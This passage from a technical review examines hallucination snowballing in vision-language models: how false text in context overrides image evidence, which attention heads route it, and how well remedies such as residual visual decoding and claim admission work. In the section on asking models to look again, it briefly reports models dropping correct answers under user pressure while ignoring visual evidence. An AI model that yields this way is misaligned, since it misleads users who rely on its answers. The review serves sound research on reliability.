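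To see which source dominated, Hua and colleagues grouped the vectors by similarity and checked whether the groups matched the objects in the images or those in the captions. The better the groups matched the requested source rather than the other one, the more accurate the model was (a correlation of 0.94 across models, collections and question types). This is unsurprising because the correlation comes from the last layer, just before the model produces its answer. It shows that the conflict is settled by that point, but not how the model settled it.

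Interventions on individual attention heads are more informative. Using 100 conflicting image-caption pairs from Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs, the researchers multiplied the output of one head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL by constants from −10 to 10. Some heads promoted the image's answer and some the caption's, regardless of the question. Others, which they call router heads, promoted whichever source the question asked about. The table shows the effect of multiplying the output of one head of each kind by 10.

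| Head multiplied by 10 | Pascal VOC: accuracy on the image | Pascal VOC: accuracy on the caption | CIFAR-10: accuracy on the image | CIFAR-10: accuracy on the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 86.0% | 34.5% | 98.3% |
| Router head | 95.2% | 92.3% | 44.5% | 98.1% |
| Image head | 96.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 90.5% |
| Caption head | 73.5% | 96.3% | 24.8% | 99.3% |

The heads identified using Pascal VOC had similar effects on the other image collections, so they are not specific to one dataset. But a single head has limited influence. Even with the image head at ten times its normal strength, Qwen2.5-VL was wrong about more than half of the CIFAR-10 images. These figures also measure the effect of changing a head's strength, which may differ from what the head does at its normal strength.

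These results are also hard to apply to a conversation. Router heads respond to a question that names the source to use, such as "What does the caption say?" A user who asks what the bench is made of doesn't tell the model whether to answer from the photograph or from its own earlier sentence.

*CRAFT* (2026) examines a similar conflict in medical models by injecting false text into the input. Removing a selected set of "arbitration heads" while keeping the input fixed reduced attention from the answer position to the injected text in later layers. This suggests that a few heads pass the false text on to the rest of the network, although *CRAFT* presents the evidence as qualitative.

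### An image that contradicts common knowledge

A conflict can also arise without any false text. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed models unusual scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete a sentence such as "The wolf is howling at the". Without the image, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the image, it gave "sun" 26% and "moon" 17%. Across 436 such examples with the image, the model ranked the common-sense word above the word that matched the image only 27% of the time.

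Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to find which components raised each word's score. Attention tended to favour the image's word, increasingly from about layer 15 of 32 and most strongly in the last four layers. Feed-forward blocks tended to favour the common-sense word, most strongly in the last layer. The architecture partly explains this division, because a feed-forward block can't draw on other tokens and so depends on attention for information about the image. It is less obvious that feed-forward blocks would favour common knowledge, but this fits earlier work that locates stored facts in them.

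Only a few heads strongly favoured one word over the other, and most were in the upper layers. The researchers selected the 20 heads that most favoured the image's word and the 20 that most favoured the common-sense word, together about 4% of the model's 1,024 heads. At the position where the answer begins, the first group gave 61% of its attention to the image and the second gave 29%, compared with an average of 22% for all heads.

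They then changed the attention weights of both groups at that position:

image weights of the image-favouring heads × (1 − λ)

text weights of the knowledge-favouring heads × (1 + λ)

A positive λ weakens the image's influence on the answer and strengthens the text's, and a negative λ does the reverse. In LLaVA-NeXT, the share of common-sense answers rose from 27% to 74% at one extreme of λ and fell to 16% at the other. In Gemma3-12B, it rose to 83% from a baseline that the paper gives as 24% in one place and 18% in another. Applying the same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

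Two further tests show how specific the image-favouring heads are. Suppressing their attention to the image did not change accuracy on POPE, the yes/no test of whether an object is present, although removing the image reduced accuracy to chance. Common-sense answers increased sharply when the researchers blanked out the 10% to 30% of image patches that these heads attended to most, but changed little when they blanked out the same number of random patches.

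The POPE result matters for hallucination because POPE's questions have the same form as "Is there a bench?" The heads that settle a clash between a strange picture and common knowledge may have no special role when a model checks for an ordinary object. A hallucinated bench is also plausible in its scene, unlike a wolf howling at the sun, so the picture does less to counter the model's expectations.

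The division between attention and feed-forward blocks is also unsettled. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed the attention heads that promote answers from stored knowledge, which changed 68% to 96% of the knowledge-based answers but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the image-based ones. It concludes that models follow the image by default and that a small set of heads overrides it. Removing groups of feed-forward layers also changed the knowledge-based answers more than the image-based ones, but usually had less effect than removing heads. No feed-forward layers in LLaVA-NeXT met the paper's criterion for promoting stored knowledge, whereas Ortu and colleagues found that feed-forward layers in the same model family tended to promote it.

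The methods may explain the difference, since the logit lens measures what a component adds directly to the scores, while removing a component measures what changes after other components may have compensated. The default is also less clear than the first figures suggest. In a second analysis with a different contrast, removing the heads changed up to 40.6% of image-based answers in some models.

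For snowballing, how false information reaches a token matters more than where it came from. Stored knowledge is in the network's weights, so a feed-forward block can supply it without using information from another token. The word "bench" in an earlier answer is in the context and, like the image, can reach a later token only through attention. The caption heads of Hua and colleagues are therefore a better guide to where snowballing might happen than the knowledge-favouring components, although the experimenters, not the model, supplied the captions.

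### The right region, the wrong answer

Attention heads may also focus on the relevant part of an image even when the model answers incorrectly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer. The early layers attended mainly to text. The deeper layers concentrated attention on the marked regions, even when the final answer was wrong.

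They used this pattern to edit the image. Their method finds the 10% of layers whose attention best matches the human markings, turns that attention into a smooth map and darkens the less-attended parts of the picture by up to half. Across eight models, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points. Telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed the score by less than one point in either direction.

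The gain is weaker evidence than it seems that the models have knowledge they don't use. The researchers could not reliably extract attention from four of the eight models (LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5), so they used Qwen2.5-VL to produce the highlighted images for them. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, therefore came from another model's attention. The four models that used attention from their own family gained 5.5 points on average. Most errors also remained. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, which leaves about four-fifths of its errors.

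Many of the questions ask the model to read text in a document or photograph. A model can attend to the right line of a receipt and still misread a digit, so correct attention doesn't prove that it extracted the right information. The test also contains no false sentence that the model could have trusted over the image. It does show that a model can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly, which is a reason not to treat such attention as protection against snowballing.

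*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found something similar in captions that models wrote themselves. Around layers 20 to 27, real and hallucinated object words drew about the same amount of attention to the image, and in both cases it converged on particular regions. The paper concludes that too little attention to the image does not cause object hallucination. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues found more scattered attention for hallucinated objects in long answers. A comparison of total attention can miss a difference in where that attention goes, so the two results may partly reflect different measurements.

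*Revisit What You See* (2025) gives a more direct sign that the image counteracts false text. The researchers fed a model's finished captions back to it word by word and recorded the probabilities it gave to objects that were in the image and to hallucinated ones. The real objects had higher probabilities on average when the image was present, but this reversed when the visual tokens were removed and the captions kept the same.

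That result doesn't show which earlier words favoured the false objects, since true sentences about a kitchen can also make a cup more likely. Of 500 captions, 176 contained a hallucinated object, and those 176 had only 190 hallucinated steps in total, so at most 14 had more than one. If the 190 steps include every false object, a first error rarely led to a second in these captions, even though they averaged about 200 tokens.

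### Attention to the model's own words

Two studies of attention to the model's own text reach opposite conclusions. *PAS* (2025) adds up the attention from each object word to the model's earlier text. The total is higher for hallucinated objects than for real ones, which the paper interprets as over-reliance on earlier output. *AdaIAT* (2026) compares 22,015 real and 9,473 hallucinated object tokens and finds that the real ones typically attend 1.5 to 2.5 times as much to the generated text. It argues that this text contains a condensed version of the visual information, which helps the model name objects correctly.

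The two findings are compatible because *PAS* sums attention over the generated tokens and *AdaIAT* averages it. Hallucinated objects tend to come late, when there is more generated text to attend to. In an invented example, a real object follows 20 generated tokens and gives them 20% of its attention, while a hallucinated one follows 100 and gives them 40%. The hallucinated object's total is twice as high, but its average is 0.4% per token, compared with 1% for the real one. Position alone could therefore produce both patterns, including a difference of the size that *AdaIAT* reports.

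Neither measure separates true earlier words from false ones. A test of snowballing would have to compare attention to "bench" with attention to a correct noun at the same position, and then change that attention to see whether the later answer changes.

### When text comes before the image

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) shows that text placed before an image changes the visual tokens' vectors. In all of the experiments above, by contrast, the visual tokens can be treated as fixed information that later tokens draw on. Song, Lepori and Pavlick placed questions such as "How many shapes are red in the image?" before pictures of coloured shapes and studied the resulting vectors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

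In the middle and later layers, a probe could detect from an object's vectors whether the question was about that object. The researchers then averaged the difference between an object's vectors when the question was about it and when it was not. Adding this average difference to another object's vectors made the model treat that object as relevant. For example, when the picture contained one green shape, adding the difference to the vectors of a blue cross could make the model count two green shapes. The interventions changed about 60% of the initially correct answers in the counting task and nearly all of them in the two other tasks, and they also worked on photographs.

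The question also changed how strongly the vectors represented an object's properties. Prompting the model to focus on shape or colour strengthened the information about that property more than the information about the other. When the researchers froze the vectors of the object in question from a given layer onwards, the model's preference for the correct answer weakened, so these changes in the vectors contribute to the answer.

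The effect requires the text to come before the image, so the assistant's sentence about the bench can't change the encoding of the photograph it describes. But if the user then uploads the photograph again, or a different one, the false description could alter the new visual tokens.

It is unknown whether a false description would do harm there. Song and colleagues did include a prompt describing objects that were not in the picture, but only as a control in a test of whether a probe could tell from the visual tokens which object a question was about. That prompt contained no question, so the probe would have stayed at chance even if the description had altered the vectors. In another test, attributes missing from the picture stayed weakly represented, but the prompts hadn't mentioned them.

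A suitable test would place "There is a bench behind her" before the photograph and apply a probe trained on real benches to the patches behind the woman. If the false sentence raised the probe's bench score on those patches, showing the image again after that sentence would give the model a less independent second view. A neutral question before the second copy, such as "What is behind the woman?", might instead strengthen the relevant details. Showing the image again could therefore help or hurt, depending on the text before it.

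### Swapping the vectors of a false noun

In most of these studies, the misleading information came from the experimenters or from the model's stored knowledge. No known study takes a false object that a vision-language model named on its own, patches the vectors of that word and measures the effect on later words, though a few come close.

*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* tested how much a model still relies on the image once the text contains a detail it needs. In a counting task with synthetic pictures, the experimenters supplied the assistant's first reply and then asked a follow-up question. Blocking the answer's access to the image hardly reduced accuracy if the reply listed the colours the question required, but accuracy fell if a reply of the same length left them out. In another test, the model stated the details itself. Replacing the image's stored vectors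 with those of another picture before it had done so moved the answer towards the other picture's count, while replacing them afterwards had less effect.

This suggests that a written detail can replace the image as the source of an answer. If the detail is false, the same process could explain snowballing, but the experiment doesn't test that. In the same experiment, two answers with an identical beginning could differ in how much they still needed the image, depending on whether the question's tokens had been able to draw on the image. The vectors of other words therefore also contain visual information, and a patching test has to keep those vectors the same.

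*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) patched vectors between continuations generated by a text-only model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The study sampled 20 continuations for each of 61 prompts, and 27 prompts produced both correct and false ones. It then copied a vector from a false continuation into a correct one at the first generated word, or the reverse. Across 24 trials per layer, the vector from a false continuation made a correct answer false in up to 87.5% of cases, while the vector from a correct continuation fixed a false answer in at most 33.3%. Sampling again without a patch gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time.

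Akarlar concludes that making a correct answer false is easy and correcting a false answer is hard. The evidence for the first claim is weak because all the controls test correction. If fresh samples are rarely correct on these prompts, almost any disturbance might turn a correct continuation into a false one. The sample sizes are also small, and the paper gives the correction rate for a single patch at layer 20 variously as 33.3%, 29.2% and 12.5%, which would be eight, seven and three trials out of 24.

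*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a more careful design, with 197 pairs of same-size images and the same question about both images in a pair, so that every token had a counterpart at the same position. It replaced only the vector of the prompt's last token with the one from the paired image, separately at each of 36 layers, and recorded the scores for the answers 1 to 9. As a check, it repeated some of the replacements with an unrelated image that matched on topic and counts.

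The same approach would work for a false noun. Suppose a model writes "There is a bench behind her" about a photograph that shows a fence there. The researchers would keep the image and the rest of the text, and compute the model's vectors once with "bench" and once with "fence", choosing nouns with the same number of tokens. In a third run, the text would still say "bench", but the vectors at that position would come from the run with "fence". Each run would end with the question "Is there a bench?", and the measure would be

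D = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

share of the harm removed = (D with "bench" − D with swapped vectors) ÷ (D with "bench" − D with "fence")

With invented values of 2.0 for "bench", −1.0 for "fence" and −0.4 after the swap, the share is (2.0 + 0.4) ÷ (2.0 + 1.0), or 80%. Counting only the two answers, the probability of "Yes" would be 88% with "bench", 27% with "fence" and 40% after the swap.

Comparing the two unpatched runs addresses the main question of how much of the later error the false noun causes. If D is almost the same with "fence" as with "bench", the later error comes from something else, such as a misreading of the image that also produced the first error. If D differs, swapping the vectors shows where the effect is located. Swapping them before the first layer is equivalent to rewriting the word. Swapping them only in higher layers leaves the lower layers working with "bench",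 so the layer at which the swap stops helping indicates how early the false information reaches the later words.

Part of that information may have moved into the words between the noun and the question. The researchers should therefore run the test twice, recomputing the vectors of those words after the swap in one run and leaving them unchanged in the other. The difference between the two results would show how much of the harm passes through those words. As a control, the researchers could swap in the vectors of another false noun, such as "bicycle", because any new noun, true or false, might weaken the link to the question about a bench.

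The objects should be ones that the model wrote unprompted but rejects when asked in a clean context. Repeating the test with the same sentence in the user's message would show whether the network processes the model's own words through a separate pathway. If removing Hua and colleagues' caption heads then reduced the effect equally whether the model or the user wrote the sentence, a general mechanism for using text would be enough to explain it.

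## Interventions as tests of the mechanism

Several remedies for hallucination act on the same routes as a swap of word vectors would, but more coarsely. Some remove the dialogue history from part of the computation, and others cut doubtful sentences from an answer. If a remedy blocks one route and errors fall, that route probably mattered, although the remedy may have reduced errors for an unrelated reason, such as making the model write less. If errors stay the same, either the route mattered little or the remedy didn't block it.

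### Residual visual decoding

Zhong and colleagues built a remedy that needs no extra training. At each step, the model makes its ordinary prediction from the image v, the dialogue history h, the question x and the answer so far, y. It also makes a prediction with the history deleted. The method then averages the two sets of logits:

final logits = α × logits(v, x, y) + (1 − α) × logits(v, h, x, y)

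At α = 0 this is the ordinary model. At α = 1 the model answers as if the conversation had just begun. A large fixed α corrects more errors, but the model then also ignores useful history, so the method adjusts α to the question. It makes another prediction from the question without the image or the history, and measures how far the image moves the prediction:

τ = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P is the history-free prediction with the image, Q is the prediction without it, and M is the average of the two. KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) over all tokens. The quantity τ, called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. The weight is

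α = min(βτ, 1)

with the constant β set to 2. If the image changes the guess a lot, the question is probably about the image, and the history loses weight. If the question is about something said earlier, the image should make little difference and the history keeps its weight.

An example with invented numbers shows one step. The assistant has mentioned a bench that isn't in the image, the user asks whether there is one, and the only possible tokens are "Yes" and "No".

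| What the model predicts from | Logit of "Yes" | Logit of "No" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, history and question | 2.0 | 0.0 | 88% |
| Image and question | −1.0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| Question alone | 0.5 | −0.5 | 73% |

Here τ is 0.30, so α is 0.60. The blended logit of "Yes" is 0.6 × (−1.0) + 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.2, and that of "No" is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.0 = 0.6. The probability of "Yes" falls from 88% to 40%, so the model now answers that there is no bench.

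Suppose instead that the photograph and the false sentence are the same, but the question alone had favoured "No", with logits of −0.5 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No". Then τ is only 0.026 and α is 0.05, and the model still says "Yes" with a probability of 86%. The weight depends on whether the image changes the model's guess, not on whether it contradicts the history, so the method can fail when the model would have guessed right without the image.

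### Results after a false description

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on MMHalSnowball, their set of planted descriptions. To check whether the model could still use the history, they also inserted a sentence naming a random six-digit number as the image's provider into the assistant's description, then asked who provided the image. The model chose between the right number, another number and "none of the options are correct".

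| Model | Decoding | Clean context | After false description | Flip rate | History test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary | 71.24% | 14.96% | 78.21% | 92.84% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Residual visual | 70.34% | 32.84% | 53.52% | 91.54% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Ordinary | 60.47% | 7.82% | 86.63% | 96.82% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Residual visual | 61.69% | 22.54% | 39.15% | 90.85% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | Ordinary | 71.81% | 15.91% | 77.18% | 95.22% |
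| ShareGPT4V-7B | Residual visual | 72.21% | 37.50% | 48.79% | 94.52% |

The clean column shows roughly how much scores vary by chance. With no history, the two predictions in the blend are identical, so the method changes nothing, and the differences of up to 1.2 points must come from the random choice of words. The gains of 15 to 22 points after the false description are much larger.

LLaVA-1.5-7B recovered about 18 of the 56 points it had lost. Some recovery was guaranteed, because raising α moves the blend towards the clean-context answer, which is right for every flipped question. The gain therefore confirms that the history caused those errors but doesn't show which part of the history was responsible.

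A more informative comparison is with visual contrastive decoding, which keeps the history but strengthens the image's contribution by contrasting the ordinary prediction with one from a distorted image. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy only from 14.96% to 17.29%, and the other two models gained about one percentage point. If a weak visual signal were the whole problem, amplifying it should have helped more. The comparison isn't decisive, because the two methods may not have been equally strong.

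Preventing a flip doesn't always produce a correct answer. In mPLUG-Owl2, the share of all questions whose answers flipped fell by about 28 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 15. About half of the prevented flips seem to have become other wrong answers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two changes were almost equal.

The method helped least with imagined objects, where the flip rate fell by a little over 14 points. The formula for α may explain why, although Zhong and colleagues don't test this. A question such as "Is there a dog in the image?" has two likely answers even without the image. If a model gives "No" a probability of 82% with the image and 50% without it, τ is only 0.08 and the history keeps 83% of the weight. A question such as "Which animal is to the right of the man?" has many possible answers, so the image can change the prediction much more.

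Strengthening the method has a drawback. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B at several values of β. The last three rows use a different measure of the image's effect, based on the KL divergence between P and Q.

| Measure | β | After false description | History test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 1 | 23.23% | 91.94% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 2 | 32.84% | 91.54% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3 | 41.30% | 87.36% |
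| KL | 1 | 37.22% | 86.57% |
| KL | 2 | 53.85% | 66.37% |
| KL | 3 | 59.36% | 49.85% |

The strongest setting is still 12 points below the clean accuracy, and it scores no better on the history test than a model picking one of the two numbers at random. The history test is also easy, because the image doesn't help the model name who provided it. A question that needs both the image and the history, such as "What colour is it?", would be a harder test of the weighting.

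### The same blend over six turns

Jiang and colleagues extended the method into conflict-aware visual rectification, which adds a step inside the network. The added step measures the model's uncertainty as normalised entropy:

U = −Σ p log p ÷ log V

Here p is the probability of each token, as read from a given layer, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. U is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all tokens are equally likely. If U exceeds a threshold, the method changes the output of that layer's feed-forward block:

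new output = (1 − λ) × ordinary output + λ × Σ wⱼvⱼ

The vⱼ are the visual tokens, and each weight wⱼ depends on how closely that token matches the vector the layer is processing. The constant λ sets how much visual information the method adds back. The method then blends the logits, using the same formula for α as residual visual decoding.

Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on MM-Snowball, their six-turn benchmark.

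| Model | Decoding | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary | 61.35% | 1.70% | 0.50% | 33.10% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Residual visual | 60.25% | 1.45% | 0.50% | 32.95% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Conflict-aware | 61.75% | 2.00% | 0.65% | 35.25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary | 51.30% | 32.75% | 3.15% | 46.90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Residual visual | 51.80% | 32.80% | 3.30% | 47.20% |
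| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Conflict-aware | 51.65% | 33.05% | 3.50% | 47.85% |

Jiang and colleagues write that their method, residual visual decoding, succeeds in "significantly flattening the performance decay curve". It had the highest turn-5 score of the seven remedies they compared, but it raised the number of correct answers in 2,000 from 10 to 13 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 63 to 70 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These gains are about one standard error of the scores, so they could be chance. The turn-1 scores also give a measure of the noise. They differ from those of ordinary decoding by 1.1 points for one model and 0.5 for the other, even though the method can't change anything at turn 1, when no history exists yet.

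The largest gain was 2.15 points, for LLaVA-1.5-7B at turn 6, after the user had told the model to look at the image again. DeCo, another remedy, corrects predictions using the network's intermediate layers and gained almost as much (2.05 points).

Jiang and colleagues also removed each part of their method, one at a time, and report a collapse from turn 3 onwards without the re-injected visual information. Without it, the method becomes a blend with the same formula as residual visual decoding. Residual visual decoding scored within 0.55 points of the full method at turns 3 to 5, so any collapse must have been small.

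The same blend gained 18 points on MMHalSnowball but nothing at turn 5 of MM-Snowball for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Jiang and colleagues don't test why, though the method's design suggests some reasons.

Without the conversation history, the model can't tell what "it" refers to. At turn 4, the user might ask "What is it made of?", meaning the bench that isn't there. With the history, the model may answer "wood". Without the history, it may take "it" to mean the phone and answer "plastic". The right reply is that there is no bench, and neither prediction leads to that reply, so no value of α would help. The image may even change the prediction a lot, which would give most of the weight to the answer about the phone.

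The question at turn 5 itself contains the falsehood, so deleting the history still leaves "Since it is wet, has it been raining?" in the input. The blend only removes errors that come from earlier turns.

Both predictions are also conditioned on what the model has already written in its current answer. On MMHalSnowball the model answered in a word or phrase, so the blend acted directly on the decisive token. Replies on MM-Snowball are open-ended, and once a reply begins with "The bench is", the history-free prediction must also continue from those words.

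The formula also suggests a different weakness in the entropy trigger. A model that has accepted a false sentence may be certain of its answer, and then the trigger doesn't fire. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, U is 0.02 if the model gives "Yes" a 95% probability and "No" 5%. Even an equal split gives only 0.07, because the formula compares the model's uncertainty with a spread over the entire vocabulary. Intermediate layers may be less certain than the final one, so the trigger could still fire there. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, gives a similar warning about methods that use a model's own state to decide when to correct it, since a confident model can be wrong.

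### Claim admission

A remedy can also act on the false statement itself, before a later turn uses it. Han and colleagues, whose captions showed how errors rise with position, propose such a method, called evidence-guided visual claim admission. It scores each sentence-like claim by how much the image raises the claim's probability:

E = [log P(claim | image, prompt, earlier claims) − log P(claim | blank input, prompt, earlier claims)] ÷ number of tokens in the claim

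The blank input is an image whose values are all zero. A score of 0.25 means that the image makes each token about 1.28 times as likely, on average. "There is a bench" might be likely in a caption of a street scene with or without the image, in which case its score would be close to zero.

The method keeps the first claim without checking it, so that the answer is never empty. It then checks the later claims in order and, at the first one that scores below a threshold, discards that claim and everything after it.

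Despite its name, the method shortens a finished caption rather than checking claims as the model writes them. A false claim can still influence the rest of the caption as the model writes it, and the method protects only later turns that use the shortened version. Han and colleagues didn't test any later turns.

The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. SPICE measures how well a caption's content matches captions written by people.

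| Threshold | Captions with a false object | Object mentions that are false | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary caption) | 21.93% | 7.07% | 21.44 |
| 0.125 | 14.73% | 6.47% | 22.23 |
| 0.25 (chosen) | 10.87% | 5.77% | 22.19 |
| 0.5 | 7.47% | 4.56% | 21.73 |
| 1.0 | 6.47% | 4.24% | 21.27 |

At its chosen threshold, the method halved the share of captions with a false object. In two other models, the share fell from 20.33% to 12.73% (MiniGPT-4) and from 21.47% to 12.60% (mPLUG-Owl2). Captioning took 1.49 times as long.

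The more serious drawback is that the method removes content. It cut short 92% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions and kept an average of 1.46 claims out of 3.33. Shortening alone would lower the error rate because early claims are more reliable. In the same captions, 4.12% of object mentions in the first claim were false, compared with 6.81% in the second. Keeping every first claim and a random 46% of second claims would leave the same average number of claims. If all claims had the same number of mentions, (4.12 + 0.46 × 6.81) ÷ 1.46 = 5.0% of the mentions would then be false, slightly below the 5.77% that the method achieved. This estimate is rough because the method also kept some later claims, but it gives little evidence that the scoring did better than shortening captions without scoring. Han and colleagues don't make that comparison.

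SPICE and the other quality measures don't show whether useful content was lost, because they compare captions with the short ones people wrote for MSCOCO, so they favour short captions. Huang therefore recommends reporting a caption's length and its supported content alongside its hallucination score.

Han and colleagues also use the contrast between the real and blank images to adjust yes/no answers. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average F1 score, which balances missed objects against false ones, rose from 84.11 to 86.48. But in POPE's adversarial setting, where questions name absent objects that usually appear with those in the picture, such as a bench in a park, accuracy fell from 83.47% to 80.97%.

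*Generate, but Verify* (2025) describes a method that acts while the model is writing. The model can produce a marker that flags an unsupported phrase, and the software monitors the marker's probability at every step. If the probability passes a threshold, the model returns to the last phrase it marked as reliable and tries again. If that fails, it goes back to the previous sentence boundary. Unlike claim admission, this method removes the false phrase before later sentences can depend on it. It doesn't forbid the same words on the next attempt, so the model may write them again.

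### Asking again in a fresh context

The easiest way for a user to block the history is to start a new conversation, upload the image and ask again. This has the same effect as setting α to 1. The flip rates are evidence that it works, because a flipped question is by definition one that the model can answer correctly when asked it alone. Evidence from histories that models partly wrote themselves is weaker. In the CEDI conversations of Li and colleagues, an automatic judge's hallucination score was 11.7 points higher when five open models could read the conversation than when they answered each question in isolation.

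A fresh context doesn't help when the image is hard, because the model may misread it the same way again. Two matching answers are therefore only weak evidence that the answer is right. Huang makes the same point about repeated samples from one model, which can all make the same mistake. Disagreement is more useful, since at least one of the answers must be wrong.

The question must also make sense by itself. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a study of text-only models, found that 36.4% of user turns in real conversations were self-contained. The rest need some rewording, which can repeat the falsehood. For example, changing "What is it made of?" to "What is the bench made of?" assumes that there is a bench, while "What, if anything, is the woman sitting on?" avoids that assumption.

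Developers can make a similar change automatically by leaving the assistant's earlier messages out of the model's input. In the same study, replacing all of those messages with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often matched the performance of the full conversation with about an eighth of the context. But a one-sentence summary of a photograph could easily still mention the bench, and the latest exchange may contain the error.

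*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) identifies a more basic problem with dropping every assistant message. Drafts, decisions and tool results may exist only in those messages, and later turns refer back to them. The paper instead uses a separate analyser that works out the task from the user's messages alone and checks the assistant's earlier output against it. The system then either adds this analysis to the context or discards the assistant's side and rebuilds the context from the task description. The test was designed so that dropping all assistant messages would be the best policy. On three of four text tasks, the method closed 55% to 84% of the gap between keeping everything and dropping those messages, and on the fourth it did better than dropping them.

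With images, the user's messages can repeat the assistant's errors. A user who can't see the photograph may ask about the bench because the assistant mentioned it. A context rebuilt from that question would still contain the bench, so the analyser would have to check the user's premises against the image too.

It is also unclear which messages a system should drop. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* found that the effect of earlier replies varies with the model and the task. It recommends treating replies selectively rather than by a uniform rule, but doesn't train or test a way of selecting them. In the multimodal conversations in *When History Helps and Hurts*, mitigation closed only part of the gap between answering in isolation and in conversation.

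### Telling the model to look again

Nearly all the models in MM-Snowball recovered at turn 6, when the user told them to look closely at the image again. On MMHalSnowball, an instruction to use the image, added to the question, did not help. A separate request may work better than one added to the question, but the two tests also used different questions and mostly different models.

A request to look again may also make the model abandon a correct answer. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small vision-language models, uses requests such as "Please re-examine the image and confirm your answer" to pressure models and counts the answers that change. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) cites the MM-SY benchmark, in which models revised correct answers under pressure while ignoring the visual evidence.

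Whether the request helps depends on how often the model was already right. If the model was right on 70 of 100 questions, and the request corrected 40% of its wrong answers but spoiled 20% of its right ones, the user would gain 12 correct answers and lose 14. If the model was right on only 40 questions, the same request would gain 24 and lose 8. MM-Snowball is closer to the second case because most models were usually wrong by turn 5, so the recovery it reports overstates what a user would gain by challenging every answer.

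*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that in text-only models the outcome also depends on how much the model is allowed to write before it answers. When the model can reason first, a challenge that adds no new information can be useful feedback. This suggests asking the model to describe the relevant area before it gives a verdict, without mentioning the answer the user suspects. For example, "Describe what is behind the woman, then say whether there is a bench" gives the model less to agree with than "Are you sure there is a bench?" No known study has tested this wording with images. The false sentence would also remain in the model's context, so a new conversation is safer when the question can stand alone.

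### Keeping unverified descriptions out of the history

Many systems have the model describe an image first and answer questions afterwards. Suppose the description is right about the relevant detail with probability r. Judging from LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMHalSnowball scores after a true description, after a false one and with none, including it pays off when

89.28r + 14.96(1 − r) > 71.24

which requires r to be above about 76%. On the five-turn VisDiaHalBench, the same calculation gives about 59% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which false answers mislead much less. These thresholds are probably too low for a model's own descriptions. The true descriptions in these tests could contain details that the model would not have seen for itself, while its own description adds little to what it can already read from the image.

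A builder can raise r by checking a description before storing it. One way is to ask the same model about each object in a separate context. Judging from the earlier experiments on re-asked claims, this would catch roughly three-quarters of LLaVA-1.5-7B's false objects, but it takes an extra call per object and misses errors the model makes both times. A separate object detector is a more independent check but covers few attributes or relations. Scoring claims against a blank image requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and would discard more than half of the description at the threshold Han and colleagues chose.

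If a system removes a claim from the model's context after showing it to the user, the user may still ask about it. The claim would then reach the model only as a false premise in the user's question, so the system also has to tell the user that it withdrew the claim.
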